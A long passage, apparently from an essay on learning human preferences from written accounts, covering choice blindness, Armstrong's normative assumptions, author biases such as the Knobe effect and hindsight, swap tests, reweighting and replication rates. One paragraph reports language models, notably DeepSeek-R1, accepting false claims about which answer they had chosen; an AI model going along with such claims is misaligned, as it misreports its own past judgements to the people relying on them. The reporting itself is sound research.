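Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task that produces training data for chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one answer on its own and had to justify choosing it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One person chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. On the next page, the same person praised the other answer as specific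 and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

These figures may understate how often participants noticed the swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, so anyone who noticed but didn't say so was counted as having missed it. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications described the answer the participant had actually chosen.

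Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested how much people notice without reporting it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs in 30 rounds, and a program swapped the chosen picture in eight of them. Participants looked at the wrong picture for five seconds before explaining why they had chosen it. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 84 per cent, including more than 80 per cent of those they had not reported at the time. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention.

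The results were less clear with 23 people and black-and-white faces. Participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest. The memory test may also overstate how many swaps people noticed, since anyone who knows about the trick can guess which pictures were wrong by picking the ones they dislike. The pupil measurements don't have that weakness, and they make it hard to believe that people are as blind to the swaps as the early studies suggested.

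This casts more doubt on written explanations than on self-knowledge. Ten people in the first experiment reported no swaps. Nine later said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew the pictures were wrong and still produced false explanations. Dana might do the same if an interviewer began with "You refused because of childcare, so tell us about that." It is safer for the interviewer to ask what happened before suggesting any cause, and to make it easy for her to say that the record is wrong.

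Language models can't simply replace human raters here. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen an answer they had rejected, and nine almost always corrected the mistake. But one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5 per cent of the false claims to 51.7 per cent when the conversation contained only its earlier choice and not its reasons. A project that asks a model to explain its old labels should therefore show it the original text and label again.

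Explaining a judgement can change it as well as misreport it. In a strawberry jam experiment that Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published in 1991, students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained tasters than students who only rated the jams. The request for reasons evidently changed the ratings, though trained tasters are a doubtful standard for what a student enjoys. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have also come to like a rejected option more within seconds of a swap. A project that collects both a rating and an explanation should record the rating first.

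### Changing the circumstances

Behaviour in a new situation gives a check that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. If childcare was what stopped Dana, she should take the promotion when it comes with a free nursery place. The three labels lead us to expect different things:

| Label | What should change her answer | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for evenings at home | Shorter hours | A free nursery place |
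| Mistake caused by fear of failing | A trial period with the right to return to her old job | A free nursery place |
| Constraint, because of childcare | A free nursery place | A trial period without childcare |

Dana's answer alone would prove little. She might accept because a year has passed, or refuse again because she was frightened as well as short of childcare. A project with many cases can use a control group. Suppose 200 people have refused similar promotions, with 100 refusals labelled "constraint" and 100 labelled "preference". Their employer repeats the offer to everyone and adds free childcare for 50 people chosen at random from each group.

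If 30 of the 50 in the constraint group accept with childcare and 10 of the 50 accept without it, childcare has raised acceptance by 40 percentage points. If the numbers in the preference group are 12 and 10, it has raised acceptance by 4 points. The "constraint" label would then identify people whose choice depended on childcare, as intended.

The experiment shows what caused the choice to change, but not whether the 30 wanted promotion all along. To conclude that they did, we have to assume that a nursery place removes an obstacle and leaves their wants alone. But the same 30 would also have accepted if people are easily swayed by free things and the gift drew them out of jobs they preferred. What we already believe about people makes this second explanation sound silly when the gift is childcare, but worth taking seriously when it is a sports car.

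Watching someone in more situations doesn't remove the need for such beliefs. Armstrong points out that even if Alice, the poker player, plainly wants money wherever we watch her, one can describe an agent who wants Bob and does exactly the same things. We reject that description of Alice because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve

One reader of Armstrong's work proposed a check that might require fewer assumptions. A person's actions and the actions she approves of should reflect the same wants, but with partly different biases. For example, people often act more impatiently than they recommend acting. A program that learned from both could treat at least some of the differences as bias.

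Suppose Dana works 50 hours a week but thinks that someone in her position should work 40. Write w for the hours she really wants, s for a bias that affects both her actions and her approval, a for a bias in her actions alone and b for a bias in her approval alone. Then

hours worked = w + s + a = 50

hours approved = w + s + b = 40

Subtracting gives a − b = 10, and s cancels out. Dana may want 40 hours and overwork by ten. She may want 50 and recommend 40 because it sounds healthier. Or she may want 30, if her upbringing makes a short week feel lazy and so adds ten hours to both figures, and her office adds another ten to the hours she works. The comparison shows that something other than her wants affects at least one of the records, but it doesn't show which one.

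Agreement between what a person does and what they approve of is no more reliable, because the same bias can affect both. If fear made Dana refuse the promotion, it could also make her tell a friend to refuse one. The comparison therefore needs an assumption about which biases don't affect approval. It is plausible that impatience doesn't, but much less plausible for a prejudice that someone both acts on and sincerely defends. The reader who proposed the method accepted that it would still need some explicit labels of what counts as a bias.

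### Predicting the next choice

A label that captures what someone wants should help predict their next choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with written descriptions that people could correct. They begin with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume she liked the small classes, but an ordinary preference model gives no basis for ruling out a taste for names early in the alphabet, which fits the choice just as well.

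A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten qualities, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. In the study, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. On held-out choices, the preference model was more accurate when restricted to the ten qualities than when restricted to ten random directions in the same data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Reasons of the kind people give evidently help explain their choices.

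After each choice, about two thirds of the participants also saw three guesses about what they liked. Some could keep or delete each guess, and others could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers compared a model that used these edits with one that used only the choices, and asked participants which resulting profile described them better.

| Choices and type of edit | Change in accuracy from the edits | Average preference for the edited profile |
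|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Participants rated their preference on a six-point scale, where a positive number means they preferred the edited profile. The edits improved prediction in three of the four groups, so people seem to know things about themselves that 20 choices don't reveal. The learning curves suggest that edits help most when the model has seen only a few choices.

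The people who kept or deleted guesses about films clearly preferred their edited profiles, but those profiles predicted their choices no better. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers adjusted the models' settings before measuring accuracy, while participants had judged profiles made with the original settings. The edited profiles may have described the viewers these people would like to be, or they may have described their tastes correctly while the people picked films for some passing reason. We can't tell which from the accuracy figure or the participants' approval. Approving a description is another self-report, as when Dana reads a description of her wishes and says "That's me".

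Abdel Haq and colleagues asked whether a language model could predict people's choices between whole lives. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of life stories, each several paragraphs long, with details such as work, friendships, income and age at death. They chose the life they would prefer for themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

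When two people read the same pair, they agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. A person's choice correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.33, or 0.36 if the model reasoned before choosing. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

When people saw the same pair of lives four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent and mostly chose the life that the majority preferred. Telling it a respondent's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight attitude questions made no meaningful difference. It had learned roughly what a typical American prefers, which may differ from what a particular respondent prefers.

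Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but moved its valuations further from the human ones. Without reasoning, the implied values, measured in income, of a longer life and of avoiding hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human values. With reasoning, they differed by 50 to 150 per cent.

A model can also predict people's mistakes. If most people in Dana's position refuse out of fear, a model that predicts she will refuse will usually be right, but an assistant that treated this prediction as her wish would help her keep refusing. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether language models recover preferences or copy biases that look like preferences. They suggest testing the models on problems with a known best decision that people often miss.

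### How high a correlation can go

Unreliable measurements put a limit on how well even a true label can do. Suppose a project asks five authors how likely each of many career decisions is to have been a mistake, and compares their average rating with a regret score from the subjects a year later. The average of five authors had a reliability of 0.68 in the earlier example, and suppose the regret score has a reliability of 0.70. If both measured exactly the same thing and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between them would be

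r_max = √(0.68 × 0.70) = √0.476 ≈ 0.69

Requiring a correlation of 0.90 would mean rejecting good ratings. For an observed correlation of 0.45, the estimated correlation without measurement error would be 0.45 / 0.69, or about 0.65.

If authors and subjects share a prejudice, such as one against refusing a pay rise, the correlation will move towards the ceiling of 0.69 without the ratings becoming any truer. If they talked shortly before answering, they may also share errors that would not appear on another day. The correlation could then exceed the ceiling, which would be a sign that the measurements weren't independent.

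Random answers and disagreement between people also limit how well a model can predict choices between life stories. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people sometimes answer at random. On that assumption, the retest correlation of 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70) is what we would expect if people answered from their real preferences about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also estimate that on an average pair, 80 per cent of people truly prefer one life and 20 per cent the other. Even with few random choices of its own, a model that always identified the majority's favourite would then reach a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39, which is close to GPT-5.4's result.

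The same assumptions imply that a model as noisy as GPT-5.4, but given each person's own preference, would reach about 0.64. Texts about particular people could help close the gap between 0.38 and 0.64. Abdel Haq and colleagues think writing may sometimes reveal life preferences better than behaviour does, because temptation and inattention affect behaviour. They mention Reddit threads about career regret as one possible source.

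### Humans judging humans

Each of these checks needs an assumption about people that itself comes from people. Armstrong describes this regress in *Normative assumptions*. Since people lie and mislead themselves, a designer might train a program to discount false statements, using a database in which somebody has labelled the lies. But those labels are human statements too. If people label their own statements, someone who misleads others about her values can also mislead them about her honesty. If other people do the labelling, the designer is using one group's biases to assess another's.

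Suppose a colleague says that Dana's sister blamed childcare only to spare Dana's pride. The project team could ask a third person whether the colleague is reliable, and a fourth about the third, without ever reaching someone whose judgement needs no checking.

Armstrong suggests starting with questions that people answer comparatively well. A program would first learn to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, then use those categories to interpret other answers. He admits that humans would still label the emotions, just as they supply everything else a program learns from, but he claims that some human answers are more useful than others. That is sensible, though he only suspects that this particular order helps and offers no test of it.

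He has also argued that we don't need to work out the right assumptions from first principles, because we can extract the ones people already use to understand each other. A critic objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences. Dana's sister has some set of rules for reading Dana, but her behaviour fits many possible sets of rules, just as Dana's behaviour fits many possible wants. The rules may also be wrong by the sister's own standards. If she would change her mind about Dana after learning more, a program that copied her present rules would preserve a mistake she would want to correct.

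Armstrong agreed that extracting the rules is no easier than extracting preferences, and said he had phrased his claim poorly. But he did not think either task was impossible. The theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, and an observer who could look inside someone's head would have more evidence. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he aims to illustrate this with algorithms that take the same actions but work differently inside, which gives us reason to attribute different preferences to them. For people, the relevant parts would be the mental tags of good and bad in which he locates preferences, though he acknowledged that treating the tags as preferences is a normative assumption.

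The critic doubted that anyone could do this soon. When Dana's sister imagines how Dana feels, her brain represents Dana's likes and dislikes as well as her own, and someone has to work out which belong to whom. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was largely science fiction for now. Even so, the critic said this approach to learning human values looked the most promising.

The critic seems right about identifiability. Learning how people interpret one another doesn't show that their interpretations are true, however many judgements of that kind a project collects. Armstrong's case still has practical force, because rules for interpreting people carry over from one person to the next. Once a project has decided that an unaffordable nursery is an obstacle rather than a matter of taste, it can apply that decision to thousands of parents, whereas learning what Dana wants reveals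 little about anyone else. Stating what counts as a preference also helps a project notice when a method has stopped working, for example because the subject has a reason to lie.

A project should therefore record the assumption behind each check beside its result. Suppose Dana blames childcare in her own account and later accepts the promotion when it comes with a nursery place. Her account supports the label "constraint" if she had no reason to save face, and her acceptance supports it if the nursery place didn't change what she wanted. Both of these separate assumptions would have to fail for both checks to mislead us, but they could fail for the same reason. If Dana was ashamed of having been afraid, she might have blamed childcare to hide it, then accepted a job she didn't want so that her story stayed consistent.

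## Finding the biases of the authors

Dana's shame would distort what she writes about herself, and the people who write about her have biases too. A colleague may say she turned down the job out of timidity when she did so because of the price of childcare, or call her decision foolish only because the person who took the job did well. Psychologists usually detect such biases by changing one detail of a story and comparing people's answers. A project can test its authors the same way.

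### Character and circumstance

Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, describe a tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation fully explains. In a well-known 1967 study, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Readers tended to think that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen their side. An author with the same tendency might hear that Dana turned down a promotion and write that she isn't ambitious, without considering whether she could afford childcare. A coder would then record her decision as a preference, even though the cost of childcare may have constrained it.

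In the early 1970s Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain other people's behaviour by character and their own by circumstances. Textbooks presented this actor-observer asymmetry as established, but Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies found an average effect close to zero, and zero after correcting for possible publication bias. For decades researchers had cited a handful of supportive studies and ignored many that found no effect or the opposite one.

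The average combines opposite patterns for good and bad events. For bad events, people blamed circumstances for their own behaviour and character for other people's, and for good events they did the reverse. The asymmetry also appeared when researchers coded explanations in people's own words, as a project would with texts about Dana. If her colleagues see the refusal as a failure, they will probably write about her nerves while she writes about nurseries. If everyone admires it, Dana may credit her values, and an outsider may point out that her partner's salary made it easy. A project therefore can't correct for the asymmetry by moving every outsider's label towards "constraint".

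### Explanations in different cultures

In 1984 Joan Miller published a comparison of Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, in southern India. Participants described misconduct they had witnessed and explained why the person did it. According to the Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, 45 per cent of the American explanations concerned the wrongdoer's personality and 15 per cent the context, compared with 15 and 32 per cent of the Indian explanations. One Indian participant had paid a worker in advance for a job the worker never did, and attributed the failure to the man's poverty. An American said that a peer who had taken credit for his ideas was selfish.

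Macmillan's *12.3 Culture*, a textbook chapter, links the difference to Western individualism and to a habit, more common in Asia, of attending to the whole setting of an event. People seem to learn their way of explaining as they grow up. American children aged 8 to 11 mentioned personality in 13 per cent of their explanations, and 15-year-olds in 30 per cent.

Those percentages come from explanations of different events, and perhaps more of the wrongdoers in Mysore really were short of money. *Culture and Cause* compares accounts of the same crimes. English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's disposition, and Chinese-language newspapers on the situation. American and Chinese students also differed in how they explained social events, but not physical ones, so the gap doesn't come from a general difference in how they think about causes.

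Authors from two cultures can also agree on the cause of an action but judge the person differently. *Not That Important Why You Did It* reports that explanations of a crime influenced European Americans more than Asians and Asian Americans when they predicted how well the offender would reintegrate. An American and an Indian author might both write that Dana was afraid, but her fear might change only one author's opinion of her. This is another reason to label the cause and the author's approval separately.

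### Knowing how it turned out

Most people who write about a decision already know what happened next. In five studies that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, students judged medical decisions and gambles after learning the result. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it had turned out well. With gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the rejected option had turned out badly. Those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count, but it affected their ratings.

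The finding about rejected options applies to Dana. When she refused the promotion, she didn't know what would happen to the post or to the colleague who took it. But her friends may write that she was wise if the post disappears in a reorganisation six months later, or that she threw away her chance if the colleague becomes a director.

This can produce many wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 people take a career risk that is right for them given what they know, and it goes badly for 300 of them. If authors call the decision a mistake in 60 per cent of the cases that went badly and 10 per cent of those that went well, they will produce 180 + 70 = 250 "mistake" labels, although nobody made a mistake. If the outcome didn't influence them and they called 10 per cent of all the decisions mistakes, they would produce 100.

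The wording of the question may reduce the outcome's influence on judgements. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's beliefs and desires, but when they assign blame or punishment, they also consider whether the person caused harm. So a project should probably avoid asking who was to blame for how Dana's career went. Wording may not be enough, though, because Cushman studied moral judgements, and the outcome affected Baron and Hershey's students even when they rated the quality of someone's thinking. It is safer to collect judgements before the outcome is known, or at least to record what each author knew about it.

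### Disapproval and intention

The most worrying bias for preference learning is that authors' disapproval changes what they believe the subject meant to do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read that a company chairman approved a programme that would raise profits and harm the environment, saying he didn't care at all about harming the environment and only wanted profit. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In both versions, the expected side effect occurred.

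Eighty-two per cent of those who read about harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then ran a military version with 42 people, in which a lieutenant sends his men up a hill without caring what happens to them. The side effect was called intentional by 77 per cent when the order moved the men into the line of fire and by 30 per cent when it took them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

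Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) found a bigger gap in a much larger replication, *Quantifying the Knobe effect*. They put the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population, and 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional while 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. Small or unusual samples can't explain a gap of 83 points.

Moral judgements may affect more than the word "intentionally", so a project may not avoid the problem by asking what someone "wanted". Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, argue that these judgements affect how people use many everyday words for states of mind, including "decided" and "in favour of". By contrast, *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) reports six studies in which judgements of intention followed what the person desired. In the last two, people rarely called a bad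 side effect intentional once they could choose among several descriptions of what the person had done. The yes-or-no question may therefore create part of the effect, because it gives readers no other way to object to the chairman's indifference.

A codebook can use this result by giving coders three options for how a person regarded an outcome: she wanted it, she expected it and accepted it, or she didn't see it coming. Suppose Dana's refusal leaves her team without a leader and the firm breaks it up. A resentful colleague writes that she "chose to let the team go under". A coder who can only pick "wanted" or "did not want" may record that Dana wanted the team to fail. Authors who answer a set question should have the same three options, since the coder can't recover a distinction that the author never made.

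### Which authors differ

A bias that varies from one author to another is easier to find than one that nearly everyone shares. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), for example, Maarten Sap and colleagues asked annotators about their politics and their beliefs about race, then had them rate how toxic online posts were. Annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. Toxicity labels therefore depend partly on who the annotators were.

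*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, covers a wider range of people. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The ranking of the models changed with the raters. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Chance explains some of this variation, because samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, which may explain part of the regional differences. But 14 people who all asked the models whether God exists still disagreed about the answers.

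Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people at random from a restricted group, such as men or white people, took the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the others. People outside the group tended to get a model they liked less. In the American sample, letting 100 white people choose worked at least as well for the population as a whole as letting a representative 100 choose. But it left non-white people worse off, which a project would miss if it checked only the overall average.

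These models are now old, but the point about sampling doesn't depend on them. PRISM can't show that any group was biased, because a person who rates an answer to her own question is reporting her own taste, and tastes may differ without anyone being wrong. But when two groups of authors disagree about what Dana wants, at least one is mistaken.

The judgements in the German study are closer to those a project would collect, and the differences between groups were modest. First-generation immigrants were about 10 points less likely than native Germans to call the harm intentional and 11 points more likely to call the help intentional, which made the gap between the stories 20 points smaller. The gap was 11 points larger among managers than among people in other jobs. Personality made no clear difference. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues had no firm predictions about groups and did not correct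 for multiple comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The gap was more than 60 points even among immigrants. After a penalty for extra variables, a statistical model that used only the version of the story fitted the answers slightly better than one that also used age, sex, income, religion and personality. Changing the mix of German authors would therefore barely reduce this bias. Hou and colleagues also found only small age and gender differences among Reddit commenters.

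### Swap tests

In a swap test, authors judge cases that are identical except for one detail about the subject, such as name, sex or group. Knobe's experiment has the same structure, with the side effect as the detail. A project that wanted to know whether authors treat men and women alike could proceed as follows:

1. Write a varied set of short cases, each in two versions that differ only in the name and pronouns, say Dana and Daniel.
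2. Give each author one version at random, so that nobody can compare the two and guess the purpose.
3. Remove names and pronouns from the finished texts before anyone codes them.
4. Compare how often each label occurs in the two sets.
5. Repeat the test with two women's names, because names also suggest age, class and ethnicity.

In an invented case, coders find "preference" in 62 per cent of 200 texts about Dana and in 48 per cent of 200 matched texts about Daniel. The gap is 14 points. Its margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

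1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 points either way, so the true gap is probably between 4 and 24 points. That is enough to suggest that authors treat the two differently, but not to say by how much. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 750 texts for each version. If the same author wrote several of the texts, the margin is wider than the formula gives, because one author's texts resemble one another.

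The coders need to be tested separately for bias. The project can change "Dana" to "Daniel" and "she" to "he" in finished texts and have the language model label them again. Since nothing else in the text changes, any consistent shift in the labels comes from the coder. The same method can test whether outcomes affect the labels, using one version in which the promoted post later disappears, one in which it leads to a directorship, and one that ends with the refusal.

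A swap test doesn't show which version authors judge correctly. They might exaggerate how much Dana likes her current job, or underestimate how much Daniel likes his. The test also works only with people who don't know the subject. Dana's sister can't judge Daniel, who doesn't exist, and she may rely less on assumptions about women in general because she knows Dana.

### Splitting the variance

A swap test examines one suspected detail at a time, whereas a crossed design doesn't require researchers to guess in advance which details will affect people's judgements. Many authors from different groups judge the same situations, and researchers work out how much of the variation in their ratings comes from the situations, the groups and the individual authors.

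Suppose 20 parents and 20 people without children rate, from 0 to 100, how likely two decisions are to have been mistakes. Their average ratings are:

| | Refusing longer hours | Refusing to retrain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| People without children | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The variance of the four ratings in the middle of the table is the average of their squared distances from the mean, 45, which is (625 + 225 + 225 + 25) / 4 = 275. Each decision's average is 5 points from 45, so differences between decisions account for 5² = 25. Differences between the groups' averages account for another 25. The remaining 225, or 82 per cent, comes from the groups disagreeing about which decision was the mistake.

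The last part causes the most trouble. If people without children were 10 points harsher about everything, the project could subtract the difference. Here, even after subtracting it, parents would still think the refusal to retrain was the worse decision, and people without children would still think the opposite. Averaging the groups would give the decisions scores of 40 and 50, which reflect neither group's view.

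Individual authors also vary within each group. Some are harsh about every case, which shows when they rate many cases and consistently score above their group. Separating a settled opinion about one case from a passing mood requires some authors to rate the same case twice. A real project would also need more than two decisions, and standard software for mixed-effects models can then estimate all the parts together, with their uncertainty.

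### Comparing outsiders with the subject

Neither test so far involves the person whose preferences are at stake. A first-person comparison sets outsiders' labels against the subject's own. Each subject describes a decision, outsiders who know about it write their own accounts without seeing the subject's, and coders label both without knowing who wrote which. Invented results for 100 decisions, with one outsider for each, might look like this:

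| Subject's account | Outsider: preference | Outsider: mistake | Outsider: constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Mistake | 7 | 11 | 2 | 20 |
| Constraint | 22 | 2 | 26 | 50 |

The two accounts match in 63 cases. In 22 of the others, the subject reports a constraint and the outsider reports a preference, while the reverse happens only twice. Careless outsiders would probably err more evenly in both directions, so these outsiders seem to be mistaking constraints for preferences. Alternatively, the subjects may be inventing constraints, since "I couldn't afford it" is a more comfortable explanation than "I didn't want to". The project can check the 22 cases against facts that don't depend on either account, such as what the local nursery charged.

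Asking each side to predict what the other will write also helps. *Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency* describes a study in which pairs of people rated how consistently one of them behaved, then guessed each other's ratings. The person being judged saw more variation in her own behaviour than the observer did, and only she was aware of the difference. Dana may therefore be able to warn the people running a project how her colleagues will misread her, while they probably don't know that they do. Asking authors whether they are biased is unlikely to help, because people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves.

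### What the remedies can fix

Reweighting gives more influence to authors from groups that are underrepresented in the collection. Suppose 800 of 1,000 texts come from people under 35 and 200 from older people, and the two groups should count equally. If younger authors call 50 per cent of refusals mistakes and older authors call 20 per cent mistakes, the raw figure is 44 per cent and the reweighted figure is 35 per cent. Reweighting also adds noise, because each older author's text now counts four times as much as a younger author's. The 1,000 reweighted texts give an average about as precise as 640 equally weighted texts would.

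Reweighting gives only a fairer summary of what authors think. It can't represent a group with no authors, and it requires the project to know who wrote each text, which forum data seldom include. It also doesn't remove any bias that the groups share. For example, a large majority of the Germans who read the chairman story will call the harm intentional, however their answers are weighted.

Recruiting more widely brings in the missing groups. PRISM gives good evidence that this protects people whom a narrow sample would overlook, at least when they are rating things for themselves. When authors judge other people, wider recruitment can also uncover a bias that a uniform group would never notice. If every author explains behaviour by character, for example, nobody is there to disagree. But the new recruits would still be strangers to Dana, so someone from Mysore might be quicker to suspect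 that money was the problem but would still be guessing.

A third option is to tell the model who wrote each text, so that it can learn that managers, for instance, call refusals mistakes more often than relatives do. In the simplest version, the model treats each rating as the sum of two parts,

rating = m + b

where m depends on the decision and b on the author's group. This lets it discount a harsh verdict from a harsh group. But if one adds 10 to every b and subtracts 10 from every m, all the ratings stay the same. The data can show that managers are 10 points harsher than relatives. They can't show whether the managers are too harsh, the relatives too lenient, or both too harsh by different amounts. An error common to all groups ends up in m, where the model will take it for a fact about the decisions.

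Someone also has to choose which kind of author the finished model should imitate. Choosing "manager" or "relative" only selects that group's bias, and there is no setting for an unbiased author. A more elaborate model could represent disagreements between the groups about particular decisions, but it would need many texts from each group.

Finally, a project can drop items on which the swap test found a gap or the groups disagreed. Removing a few badly worded cases is sensible, but removing every disputed one would leave mostly easy decisions and would not remove shared biases. The chairman story would pass almost any filter for agreement, because nine in ten German respondents gave the same answer to the harm version.

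Changing the question is often better than discarding the answers. Offering separate options for "wanted" and "expected and accepted" addresses the confusion directly, as does collecting judgements before the outcome. The project can then repeat the swap test to see whether the gap has shrunk.

### When one side's bias is another side's value

All of this assumes that we know which influences count as biases. Armstrong raises the difficulty in *Normative assumptions* with three variants of the anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers hear a random number and offer more when it is high. In the second, the seller either compliments or insults them, and they offer more after a compliment. In the third, the seller does the same, and the buyers know that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. (Armstrong would bet that compliments raise prices, but he didn't run the experiment.)

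As with the three pairs of chocolates, the behaviour is the same each time but the verdict differs. Armstrong calls the first case a bias and the last perfectly rational, and puts the second somewhere in between. He thinks we judge this way because the stories we tell about ourselves feature a few large emotions, such as shame and joy. Refusing to enrich someone who has just humiliated you in public fits such a story, but a fondness for prices near random numbers doesn't, so we treat the fondness as a quirk that a person could lose without becoming someone else. He admits that people and cultures would draw the line between bias and rationality in different places.

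One can always explain an apparent bias as an odd pleasure, as with the man bidding for chocolate. A reader of the post pointed out that even someone who trades in circles and loses money each time might enjoy trading.

The objection applies to swap tests too. When we change Dana to Daniel and call the resulting gap a bias, we assume that sex is irrelevant to the label. But suppose that, among people who refuse such promotions, more women than men prefer their present jobs. An author who knows this, and nothing else about the subject, could reasonably write "preference" more often for Dana. We might still not want that label, because it is based on women in general and we are trying to learn about one woman. Whether we want it depends on what we think labels are for, which we can't settle by measuring the 14-point gap.

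The objection is right that no test can identify a bias without a prior view of what should matter, but that doesn't make every influence on an author equally legitimate. Authors are judging what the subject wanted, and their own values are usually poor evidence of that. Knobe's chairman stated the same indifference in both stories, so someone who concludes that he wanted the harm but not the help is relying on their own disapproval. Even if disapproval is part of what "intentionally" means in ordinary speech, as some philosophers believe, it shouldn't affect a label for what the chairman wanted.

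The harder cases resemble the seller's insult. Dana's manager may see her fear of failing as an obstacle to the job she wants. Her sister may see it as a sensible part of Dana's character that has kept her out of trouble before. Neither is obviously biased, and they may agree on all the facts. The project can label the decision both ways and see whether the ranking of the two jobs changes. If it does, Dana should get to say whether she would rather be rid of the fear or listen to it.

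## Using published psychology as the source of labels

Few projects can go back to every subject and ask which of her fears she wants to keep. Psychologists have already published thousands of judgements about which choices are mistakes, and Armstrong has suggested starting from those. He thinks that if an AI understood human concepts well enough, it might only need to be told to read a collection of psychology research and "take it as roughly true", which would bring in many normative assumptions at once. A reader asked whether Armstrong, who does understand human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions by reading the same papers.

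### What a psychology paper supplies

Many papers on decision-making describe a situation, report what people did and explain which part was a mistake, which is everything a coder needs. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. About two thirds said they would if the calculator cost $15, but only 29 per cent if it cost $125. Tversky and Kahneman saw this as inconsistent, because the drive and the saving are the same in both cases. A coder could record a preference for saving money and time, and the mistake of judging the $5 as a share of the price.

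In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) describe normative assumptions as labelled data points of this kind, and think that writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex. Published research provides a long, ready-made list. It also includes details that forum comments lack, such as the exact question and a comparison group.

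However, the subjects of these papers are groups of strangers. A program could connect Dana's refusal with research on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one has, but it would learn nothing about her by doing so. The papers also need the same checks as any other written judgement.

### Whether the effect exists

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, compared with 36 per cent of the repeats. Many Labs 2 (2018) retested 28 findings on more than 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories, and replicated 15 of them.

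*Should We Trust Social Science Research?* (Stewart-Williams) summarises a *Nature* study in which Andrew Tyner and colleagues retested 274 findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Their samples were big enough to give a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting each effect at its original size. About 55 per cent of the findings held up, and even those effects were only around half as large as originally reported. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates were similar across fields. An AI that took a randomly chosen paper as roughly true would therefore run a substantial risk of being wrong.

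A failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is absent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that none of 13 methods for deciding whether a replication has succeeded was reliable at typical sample sizes with only one original study and one replication. Combining the two results, with a correction for likely bias in the original, works better. For Tyner's findings, the combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, but still pointed to some effect in 59 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the method. A project should store the combined estimate rather than a pass or fail.

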